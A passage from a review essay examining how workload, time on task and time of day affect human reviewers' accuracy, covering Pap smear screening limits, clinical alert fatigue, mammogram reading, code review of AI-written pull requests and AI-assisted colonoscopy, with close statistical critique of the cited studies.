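With only three people, one person's habits can dominate the result. Technologist 3 accounts for most of the fall in abnormal calls, nearly all of it in the middle phase. Technologist 1 called more slides abnormal in the middle phase than before speeding up. Elsheikh and colleagues note that Technologist 1, who cut full reviews the least, also had the smallest fall in abnormal calls. The pattern does not hold between the other two, because Technologist 2 cut full reviews more than Technologist 3 but had a smaller fall in abnormal calls.

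All three technologists also went through the phases in the same order, so anything else that changed over the eight weeks, such as growing boredom with reading only Pap slides, would look like an effect of workload. Returning them to their usual speed for a final two weeks would have helped to separate such changes from the effect of workload. Long hours probably don't explain the results, because by the last phase the technologists were finishing all the available slides before their shift ended. The study is therefore more about haste than about hours of work.

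Another group, Levi and colleagues, repeated the design with FocalPoint, a competing system that selects ten fields instead of 22. Tarik Elsheikh, who led the first study, summarises their results in a presentation. Three technologists went from 76.7 slides a day to 114.1 over six weeks. The share of slides they fully reviewed halved, from 38% to 19%, and the share they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Elsheikh also reports that the false-negative fraction rose from 1% to 6.9% and describes this as a 60% increase, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The similar results make it less likely that the first study's findings were peculiar to one laboratory, but the second study had the same fixed order and also had only three participants.

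### The US limit of 200 slides a day

US rules allow a technologist to screen at most 100 ThinPrep slides a day without a machine. When the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, it accepted a limit of 200 slides in a working day of at least eight hours. The manufacturer's trial, with eight technologists at four sites, reported average rates of up to 230 slides a day.

The trial got the figure of 230 slides a day by scaling up to eight hours, and none of the technologists actually averaged that many. The technologist with that rate screened for an average of 4.2 hours a day, according to Elsheikh's presentation, and so averaged about 121 slides. The trial's highest rate, 320 slides a day, was the fastest hourly rate scaled up in the same way. FocalPoint's limit of 170 had a similar origin, since none of the 12 technologists whose workloads its manufacturer reported screened for more than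 five hours a day.

Scaling up assumes that a person screens as quickly and accurately in the eighth hour as in the first, which the trials did not test. The trials also left out work that technologists do in practice, such as checking the patient's history in detail and entering the result. Elsheikh calculates that reviewing 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide takes 48 seconds and computer work takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, each field would get 8.9 seconds.

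The FDA's 2010 rule, which counts a slide without a full review as half, makes the daily limit depend on how often a technologist does full reviews. If *r* is the share of slides that a technologist fully reviews, the number of slides allowed in a day is

100 ÷ (0.5 + *r*)

A technologist who fully reviews 25% of slides can therefore screen 133 a day, one who reviews 15% can screen 154, and one who reviews none can still screen 200. Full reviews count for more under the rule because they take longer, but this means a technologist under pressure to produce more can stay within the limit by doing fewer of them. The three technologists in Indianapolis took the same shortcut. The FDA warned laboratories never to treat the limit as a target.

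By the 2010 count, the Indianapolis technologists averaged about 66 slides a day at their usual speed and 83 at their fastest. If their detection did fall, it fell at workloads well below the legal limit. In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended that a laboratory's average not exceed 70 slides a day by this count. It also recommended that technologists fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. A technologist who fully reviews 20% of slides would reach a count of 70 after screening 100 slides (Elsheikh, 2015). Several professional societies endorsed the recommendations.

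The task force also drew on a review of studies that compared screening with and without the ThinPrep system. Technologists consistently found more high-grade lesions with the system than without it at workloads of 60 to 103 slides a day, but the advantage disappeared above 103. These comparisons were between different laboratories and studies, so other differences between them may have contributed.

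Few laboratories seem to have worked near the legal limit. In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh cites, every hospital laboratory averaged 80 slides a day or fewer, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. The survey counted every slide as one. But it covered only about 5% of the workforce, and few large commercial laboratories took part, although they probably had the strongest reasons to push for high slide counts.

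### Digital systems with shorter reviews

Newer software has reduced the time each case takes. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, compared Hologic's Genius system with the same company's ThinPrep Imaging System on 1,500 cases at a Dallas laboratory. Two pairs, each a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, reviewed their cases on both systems, two weeks apart. The average review took 138.0 seconds with ThinPrep and 70.1 seconds with Genius.

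Reviews were shorter with Genius than with ThinPrep, and reviewers called more cases abnormal (10.0% against 6.3%), the opposite of what happened in Indianapolis. Of the 87 cases the laboratory had originally diagnosed as abnormal, reviewers identified 74 with Genius and 66 with ThinPrep, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .126). They agreed with the original diagnosis on 92.0% of negative cases with Genius and 96.1% with ThinPrep.

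A rough signal detection calculation from these figures gives a d′ close to 2.7 with both systems, and a c of about 0.7 with ThinPrep and 0.3 with Genius. Reviewers were about equally good at separating normal from abnormal cases on both systems, but needed less evidence to call a case abnormal on Genius. The calculation treats the original diagnosis as correct, which may favour ThinPrep, since the laboratory was using ThinPrep at the time.

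The same laboratory later published its working records on 512,177 Pap tests in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The number of cases per technologist per day rose from 74.5 before the laboratory introduced Genius in August 2024 to 94.7 afterwards. One newer technologist, who screened only Pap tests, went from 61.1 cases a day to 122.5. The share of tests reported as atypical or worse rose from 4.9% to 6.4%.

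The laboratory concluded that the gain in speed had not compromised diagnosis. The higher share of abnormal results is evidence against the kind of undercalling seen in Indianapolis, but Weatherhead and colleagues had no biopsy results to confirm that the additional findings were disease. In the earlier comparison, only about 8 of the roughly 55 extra abnormal calls were on cases the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal. Both studies had co-authors from Hologic. Newer technologists would also probably have become faster with experience on any system.

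Technologists can review more cases a day and still spend less time reading. In the 2025 comparison, they took 133.2 seconds per case with ThinPrep and 64.8 with Genius. At those speeds, 74.5 cases would take 2.8 hours with ThinPrep, and 94.7 cases would take 1.7 hours with Genius. A daily slide limit set for one system is therefore hard to apply to another. Neither study varied the workload on the new system, so neither can show how many cases a day it takes for accuracy to begin to fall.

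### Alerts and reminders

When a doctor opens a patient's record or prescribes a drug, hospital software may display an alert. Doctors override these alerts by default, so if workload affects their responses, they should override more of them as it rises. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Hospitals often blame alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two mechanisms. One is overload, in which clinicians have too little time or attention to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times.

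Ancker and colleagues tested both with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. The software showed the clinicians 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers calculated each clinician's average acceptance rate and compared the rates of clinicians whose work differed.

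| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of reminder acceptance rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per encounter | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) |
| 100 more encounters a year | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) |
| One more drug alert per encounter | 1.91 (1.39 to 2.64) |

A ratio of 0.70 means that acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per encounter. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Neither the number of encounters a year nor the number of patients made a detectable difference. The point estimate for encounters implies that a clinician with 1,000 more a year would accept about 10% more reminders, and the interval is narrow enough to make a large harmful effect unlikely.

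Drug alerts were less informative, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. The largest difference in that rate was between professions, with nurse practitioners more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert after adjustment for the other factors.

#### Two explanations for the 30%

The result for reminders fits overload, but it also fits the simpler explanation that clinicians act on roughly the same number of reminders however many they see. If a clinician who gets three reminders per encounter accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per encounter, the model predicts that one who gets four will accept 14%, or 0.56. The acceptance rate falls by almost a third, but the number accepted changes very little. This would happen if the extra reminders were mostly irrelevant, or if clinicians had time for only one or two extra tasks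 per visit. Ancker and colleagues could not distinguish these cases because they did not judge whether individual reminders were appropriate.

Repeated reminders have a similar problem. Clinicians overrode a repeated reminder for the same patient 87.9% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9% of the time if they had accepted it. A clinician who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test can dismiss the second reminder without being tired or overloaded.

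The rise in acceptance among clinicians who received more drug alerts is another reason for caution. If the extra alerts caused it, interrupting people more would make them more responsive. Ancker and colleagues instead suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take. Unmeasured differences could equally have produced some of the 30%.

#### Why the comparison cannot show fatigue within a day

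Each clinician's acceptance rate in this study is an average over all their working hours, so comparing these rates cannot show whether acceptance changes during the day. For example, one doctor might see two reminders per encounter and accept 30% of them all day, while another sees five and accepts 12% all day. Comparing the two would show a strong link between the number of reminders and the acceptance rate, even though neither doctor's rate changes during the day. If both doctors accepted half as many reminders by late afternoon, a comparison of their averages would not reveal the drop.

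The null result for encounters has the same limitation. A doctor with 1,000 encounters a year might see four patients a day, five days a week, or twenty patients on one day a week. The annual count is the same, but only the second schedule has a heavy day. The study therefore gives no evidence that busier clinicians accept fewer reminders overall, but it doesn't show whether any clinician accepts fewer on a busy day.

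Ancker and colleagues also followed acceptance over time, which is a more suitable test of desensitisation. Of the six newly introduced reminders with enough data, covering 46 clinicians, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and patients who came later in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle which result is more typical.

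#### Alerts per day

Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, used a daily count of alerts, which is closer to what a reviewer experiences. They examined 562,799 medication alerts that 4,575 staff at a children's hospital in Cincinnati received over two years. They measured the share of alerts after which the prescriber cancelled or changed the order, and expected it to fall as daily alerts rose.

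The share rose to a peak of 38% at 49 alerts a day. The peak came at 22 a day for dose alerts, 40 for allergy alerts and 60 for drug interaction alerts. Dexheimer and colleagues concluded that more alerts in a day did not directly lead to a weaker response.

The figure of 49 is not a recommended number of daily alerts. The average member of staff received only 123 alerts in two years, so anyone who received 49 in one day was doing unusual work, and the curve was not adjusted for who those people were. Dexheimer and colleagues suggest that some specialties, such as cancer care, may generate far more alerts than others because standard dosing rules treat many of their normal orders as overdoses. The software could also credit a single action to several alerts displayed together, although most ordering sessions contained only one order. The study is good evidence against a simple rule that response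 falls with every extra alert, but it can't show how the same prescriber would respond on light and heavy days.

Other research is inconclusive. Ancker and colleagues describe an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also describe a trial of public health messages in which the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. However, the trial measured memory, which is different from deciding correctly about a message.

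#### What counts as alert fatigue

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one that stated how to establish whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the relationship between the two that researchers need to test. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

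An override rate alone cannot show fatigue, for the same reason that an acceptance rate alone cannot show a loss of sensitivity. If a hospital installs poor alerts, careful doctors will override most of them from the first day. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences on the response. Neither the New York study nor the Cincinnati study shows alert fatigue by that definition, because neither assessed which responses were appropriate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is untested.

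Interviews suggest why the number of alerts may matter less than their timing. Hospital staff quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders in the New York study appeared at that moment. One interviewee reported no fatigue, explaining that the alerts were not useful enough for staff to rely on.

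### Mental load and automation bias

An experiment on electronic prescribing does not fit well with the AHRQ's suggestion that a heavy workload might also increase automation bias. In the experiment, published in 2018, David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for imaginary patients in a simulated system. Some scenarios were simple and others complex. The software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no help.

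The researchers predicted that complex scenarios would raise cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, and that higher load would increase automation bias. Complex scenarios did raise cognitive load. But when the software was wrong or absent, the students who missed prescribing errors had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them. The researchers suggest that these students missed the errors because they put too little effort into the task.

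The direction of cause is uncertain, because checking a prescription thoroughly both takes effort and reveals mistakes. The experiment also varied the difficulty of each case, not the number of cases or the time available, so a result from students facing one complex patient may not apply to a technologist with 118 slides to finish. Still, the result casts doubt on using reviewers' self-reported effort as a warning sign, since those who report the least strain may have stopped checking.

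### Code review at twice the load

Software companies have recently increased reviewers' workload on a large scale. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the main code. AI tools now write much of the code in these requests, so the colleague is often reviewing algorithmic output. The easiest response for the reviewer is to approve the request without comment.

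*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The monthly number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

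The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews became thinner as well:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| No human review | 11% | 32% |

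The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. As with the reminders in New York, each person seems to have done a fairly constant amount of careful work and given the additional cases the default response.

A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read every line and found nothing to say, or may have seen that an AI reviewer had already raised the important points. He and colleagues describe how reviewing changed at one company over time, but don't try to estimate the cause. Workload grew, AI-written code spread and AI reviewers were introduced during the same period. The company may have reduced human review because people could not keep up, or because managers and developers thought the automated reviews were good enough.

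#### Merge and revert rates

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. They judged it mainly by the merge rate, which is the share of pull requests that the company accepted, and the revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that did not merge grew from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality, as He and colleagues recognise, because it depends on the reviewers' standards as well as on the code. If 10% of pull requests are faulty, and reviewers reject 80% of the faulty ones and 1% of the sound ones, about 91% will merge. If the share of faulty requests then doubles to 20% and overloaded reviewers catch only 40% of them, about 91% will still merge, but six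 times as many faulty changes will enter the program.

Reverts happen after the merge, so they would reveal some of that damage. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. They found no significant difference. These results are evidence against a sharp rise in changes that obviously break the program.

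Reverts are a weaker measure of faults that take longer to appear. Someone has to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change before reverting that change, and a security flaw or hard-to-maintain design may go unnoticed for months. Developers may also fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times by He and colleagues' estimate, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company's records could not show whether those fixes were for old faults or for faults in the new code.

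#### Other evidence on code review

Studies of other organisations also report less human review, though with weaker evidence about the cause. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and links the growing volume of AI-assisted work to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The researchers chose developers with heavy review loads, so the interviews can't show whether those with light loads behave differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

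Comparing AI-written and other code within the same period helps to separate the effect of AI authorship from a general rise in workload. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) made this comparison for open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Another human typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Much of it may therefore reflect who submitted the code, for example a few prolific developers whose work is rarely reviewed, rather than reviewers treating AI-written code differently.

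## Time on task and time of day

Even with a steady workload, a reviewer sees some cases when rested and others after hours of work. If the reviewer's judgment changes over those hours, the cause may be the number of cases reviewed since the last break or the time of day.

### The vigilance decrement

Lapses by wartime radar operators led psychologists to study the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch. Operators watching for submarines began to miss more of them after about 30 minutes, and those watching for aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Psychologists explain the decrement either by overload, in which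 sustained attention uses up mental resources, or by underload, in which a dull task lets the mind wander.

Almost all the evidence comes from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, but only four of people doing their real jobs. A brief wartime report on radar operators found a decrement, and a later study of 16 operators found none. In the third study, at an airport, the X-ray system mixed simulated threats with real bags. Screeners allowed to work for up to 60 minutes found as large a share of these threats as screeners who stopped after 20, but a decline appeared when the bags came quickly. The fourth study, of Norwegian breast screening, found a small decline.

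Laboratory tasks differ from most review work in two ways that could matter. Their signals disappear, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one, and the experimenter sets the pace. A mammogram or Pap slide stays in view until the reader has finished with it, so a reader whose mind wanders can look again, and the lapse may only slow the reading.

### The CO-OPS trial of mammogram reading

The largest field test is CO-OPS, a randomised trial in the English breast screening programme. In the trial, 360 readers at 46 centres examined the mammograms of 1,194,147 women (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*). The readers worked without AI, so the trial is only indirect evidence about how people review algorithmic output.

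In this programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The mammograms come in batches with a median size of 35 women, and both readers normally start at the top of the list. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, any fall in vigilance then affects both readers while they examine the same women. If one reader starts from the bottom instead, a woman at either end of the batch has at least one fresh reader, who may catch a cancer that the other misses.

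Software randomly assigned the two readers to see each batch in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, which is just outside the interval. Disagreements should also have been more common with opposite orders if one reader was fresh while the other was tired, but they occurred for 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order.

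The trial had some practical weaknesses. At 30 of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres whose software hid that decision. Readers also departed from the plan for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, for example by changing the order of the cases.

A more basic limitation is that reversing the order is a weak test of whether individual readers become less accurate during a batch. Suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half and 80% in the second, the two readers' misses are unrelated, and a cancer counts as found if either reader catches it. Reading in the same order, the pair miss 1% of cancers in the first half (10% of 10%) and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. Reading in opposite orders, they miss 2% throughout. Reversing the order would therefore add only about 27 cancers to the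 5,212 found in the same-order group, and the trial's margin of error was about 200. The gain would be larger if tiredness made both readers miss the same difficult cancers. The null result is good evidence that reversing the order is not worth the trouble, but much weaker evidence about whether an individual reader's attention declines.

#### Fewer recalls, about as many cancers

In an exploratory analysis planned after they saw the main results, the researchers tracked the first reader's decisions by position in the batch. The recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman to 4.6% for the fortieth. The odds of detecting a cancer barely changed over the same 40 cases (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048).

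On these figures, readers became more accurate as they went on, because they sent fewer healthy women for tests while still finding about as many cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers begin with a very low threshold for recall and call back women with minimal signs of cancer. Raising the threshold slightly would then spare mainly healthy women from further tests.

However, a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the vigilance decrement in laboratory studies usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully. A decline might have begun soon after the readers finished.

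### Up to 200 mammograms without a break

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next. For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined these batches into longer sessions, which ended when a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. They also added cancers found within three years of a clear result, to estimate how many the readers had missed.

The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The starting figure is lower than in 2016 because the new model adjusts for the women's age and screening history and leaves out the first case of each session. Readers also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per case to 55.1 by the 200th. Cancer detection did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that screening programmes should let readers work through as many as 200 cases if they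 wish, with breaks as they choose.

The result does not rule out a modest fall in cancer detection as cases accumulate after a break. For every five additional cases since the last break, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). This compounds to about 4% lower odds over 100 cases and about 8% lower odds over 200 cases, where the interval runs from roughly 20% lower to 3% higher.

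That is very close to the Norwegian result, though the researchers treat the two as partly in conflict. In Norway, 148 radiologists read the mammograms of 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases, cancer detection fell by 5% and unnecessary recalls fell by 19%. Per 1,000 women, the radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer unnecessary recalls, or about 50 fewer unnecessary recalls for each cancer they no longer found.

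A stricter criterion for recall could account for a loss of this size even if readers remained just as able to tell cancers from normal cases. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers at the start of a session, close to the 81% that English screening caught overall. If the recall rate falls from 4.66% to 3.24% by the 200th case only because the criterion has become stricter, the equal-variance signal detection model implies that the reader will by then catch about 74% of cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour this explanation, because d′, which measures the ability to tell cancers from normal cases, stayed about the same. However, they expect the stricter criterion to lead to fewer additional missed cancers than the model implies.

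Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers who returned after at least eight hours started with a recall rate of about 5%. When the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the starting rate was 4.7%. A short break therefore seems to return readers most of the way to their original standard, which in this task meant more false alarms.

Recall also fell when readers worked through the list backwards, so differences between the women at the start and end of a batch did not cause the trend. It also appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, which rules out the possibility that readers with low recall rates produced it by working longer sessions. However, readers chose when to stop and could take a break if their attention was slipping. The findings therefore apply better to reviewers who control their own pace than to those who have to clear a queue before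 they can rest.

### A full day of reading images

In an experiment described in *Fatigue in radiology*, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases, once before and once after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. If readers' impressions of cases with and without fractures follow normal curves of equal spread, this means d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. In a similar experiment with chest scans, the trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but the experienced radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly.

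Records from clinical work show a similar decline at the end of very long shifts. When trainees worked for more than ten hours, about 2% of their reports from the last two hours needed a major correction, compared with 1% earlier. These studies cannot separate time on task from time of day, because readers who had worked longer were also working at a later hour.

Breast screening offers some evidence that time on task and time of day can have opposite effects on recall. An analysis of part of the CO-OPS data compared three periods of the day. Readers were about 7% more likely to recall a woman in the evening than at other times, although recall fell with each additional case within a session. Cancer detection did not differ significantly between the periods. Excluding readers who never worked in the evening gave a similar result.

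### Pap slides in the morning and afternoon

*Does the time of day or weekday affect screening accuracy?* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) provides direct evidence about time of day. It compared how often four technologists who used the ThinPrep Imaging System called slides abnormal at different times. The study lasted eight months, according to *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011).

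Two of the four technologists found significantly fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon than in the morning, mainly because they reported fewer atypical cells. They also worked faster in the afternoon, and the increase in speed was strongly correlated with the drop in abnormal findings. A third technologist reported fewer atypical cells but more low-grade lesions in the morning, which suggests that this person distinguished the two categories differently at different times. Elsheikh and colleagues found no overall pattern and recommended tracking technologists individually.

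In the workload study, the share of atypical calls that tested positive for HPV rose as technologists called fewer slides abnormal, a sign of a stricter criterion. In the time-of-day study, that share fell along with the abnormal rate. This is more consistent with reduced sensitivity, as would happen if a hurried technologist overlooked suspicious cells, but it could also occur if fewer of the women with afternoon slides carried the virus.

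The link with speed makes it hard to attribute errors to the time of day itself. A technologist who hurries to finish by five o'clock might make the same mistakes when hurrying at ten in the morning. If haste is the cause, a laboratory could address it by limiting the pace of work, but not by moving work to the morning.

Differences between weekdays are less convincing. Three of the technologists found significantly fewer abnormal slides on one day of the week than on another, but the low day was Monday for one and Friday for the other two. Five working days make ten possible pairs, so without a correction for multiple comparisons, a technologist would have nearly a 30% chance of at least one significant difference even if the days did not differ.

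### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps while withdrawing it. A polyp can pass out of view in seconds, so the task is more like watching radar than reading a mammogram. Doctors judge the quality of a colonoscopy partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer.

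In *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI prevents detection from declining during the day. They combined 1,780 procedures from two randomised trials at a hospital in Wuhan, China. Early procedures ended between 08:00 and 10:59 or 13:00 and 14:59, and late ones ended in the last two hours of the morning or afternoon session. This therefore comes closer to comparing time on task within a half-day than to comparing morning with afternoon.

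The trials tested two tools. One is a polyp detector that flags suspicious areas on the screen, and these flags are an ordinary algorithmic output. The other is a quality monitor that times the withdrawal, tracks its speed and alerts the doctor to areas the camera may have missed. The main result pools patients whose doctors had either tool or both.

| Tools in use | Adenoma found, early | Adenoma found, late |
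|---|---|---|
| None | 49 of 357 (13.73%) | 15 of 263 (5.70%) |
| Any AI | 157 of 684 (22.95%) | 105 of 476 (22.06%) |
| Polyp detector only | 42 of 166 (25.30%) | 15 of 102 (14.71%) |
| Quality monitor only | 68 of 349 (19.48%) | 55 of 275 (20.00%) |
| Both | 47 of 169 (27.81%) | 35 of 99 (35.35%) |

Lu and colleagues concluded that AI could eliminate the decline. (A summary line in the paper says that unaided detection was higher in late sessions, but the tables show the opposite.)

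Showing that the decline differs between two groups requires a test of interaction, which compares the two declines directly. It is not enough that the decline is significant in one group and non-significant in the other. The paper's main text reports the odds ratios side by side instead of giving such a test. A rough test based on those ratios gives P = .008 for any AI compared with none, so the pooled result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

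The polyp detector does not explain that result. With the detector alone, detection fell by more than ten percentage points, and the same rough test gives no sign that this decline was smaller than the unaided one (P = .7). The published P value for the decline itself is .08 after adjustment, while the raw counts give about .04. The quality monitor, which alerted doctors when they were moving too fast, seems to have protected late procedures (interaction P = .01 for the monitor alone).

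The withdrawal times support this explanation. Doctors commonly aim to spend at least six minutes on withdrawal. Counts calculated from the published percentages show that unaided doctors did so in 53% of early procedures and 43% of late ones. In the pooled AI group, the figure was 81% both early and late. Haste is probably only part of the explanation, because unaided detection also fell from 17.46% to 7.08% among procedures with at least six minutes of withdrawal.

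#### How firm the Wuhan result is

The size of the decline in unaided doctors' detection rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 15 late detections. Their late detection rate was 5.70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 9.2%. In the late afternoon, they found adenomas in only 2 of 98 patients, and in none of the 54 whose procedures ended after four o'clock.

The trials randomised patients to AI or no AI, but not to a time of day. Patients seen late in the day were slightly younger than those seen earlier, and fewer of them had come for routine screening (56% versus 64%). The analysis adjusted for these differences, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

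Pooling the trials also weakens the randomisation. The first trial, in 2019, had six doctors with one to three years' experience. The second, in 2020, had four doctors who had each done more than 2,000 screening colonoscopies, one of whom had also taken part in the first. The first trial supplied 56% of the unaided patients, 31% of those in the AI group and none of those with the detector alone. Some of the apparent effect of AI may therefore come from differences between the doctors. The analysis adjusted for experience, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which group of doctors had the most.

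#### Other colonoscopy studies

Later studies give conflicting answers about whether a polyp detector helps more or less as the day goes on.

Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, randomised 400 patients in Riga to examination with or without an AI detector. Two doctors carried out the examinations. The detection rate without AI was 24.04% in the morning and 17.65% in the afternoon. With AI, it was 32.00% and 28.72%. None of the differences between AI and no AI was statistically significant. An assistant ensured that each withdrawal took at least seven minutes, which limited how much the doctors could rush in either group.

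*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), a quasi-randomised trial, also reports a larger benefit from AI later in the day. But in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's daily schedule and found that the benefit disappeared in later procedures. Without AI, the adenoma detection rate was 39.4% in the first three procedures and 40.9% in the fourth to seventh. With AI, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

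| Study | Gain from AI, earlier | Gain from AI, later |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, any AI | 9.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Wuhan, detector only | 11.6 points | 9.0 points |
| Riga | 8.0 points | 11.1 points |
| Quasi-randomised trial | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Montreal | 10.5 points | −1.0 points |

Huang and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as the explanation, but this remains a guess because their abstract does not report how many prompts doctors ignored. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives P = .06 for the difference between the aided and unaided trends. The study did not randomise patients to AI. In Riga, the apparent rise in benefit could easily be chance (P = .6 by a similar calculation).

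Current evidence doesn't establish whether a detector's benefit changes during the day. However, the Montreal result and the detector-only result from Wuhan both show that detection with the software can fall by about ten points between early and late procedures. A hospital that installs a detector therefore can't assume that late patients will get as good an examination as early ones.

Research on unaided colonoscopy is also mixed. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who worked all day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning patients and 21.0% of afternoon ones, while those who worked half-days showed no effect of timing. Since both groups worked in the afternoon, this suggests that the decline came from hours already worked rather than the time of day. But CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported in 2019 on a study that found no drop in detection as the day went on, even when doctors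 were running late.

### A prompt for flu vaccination

The software in the colonoscopy studies helped doctors see something. Other software prompts people to make a decision, which lets researchers test whether they respond differently to the same request at different hours. In *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time*, Kim, Day and colleagues (2018) measured how often clinicians ordered a flu vaccine for patients who were due for one. The study covered three flu seasons at 11 primary care practices in and around Philadelphia.

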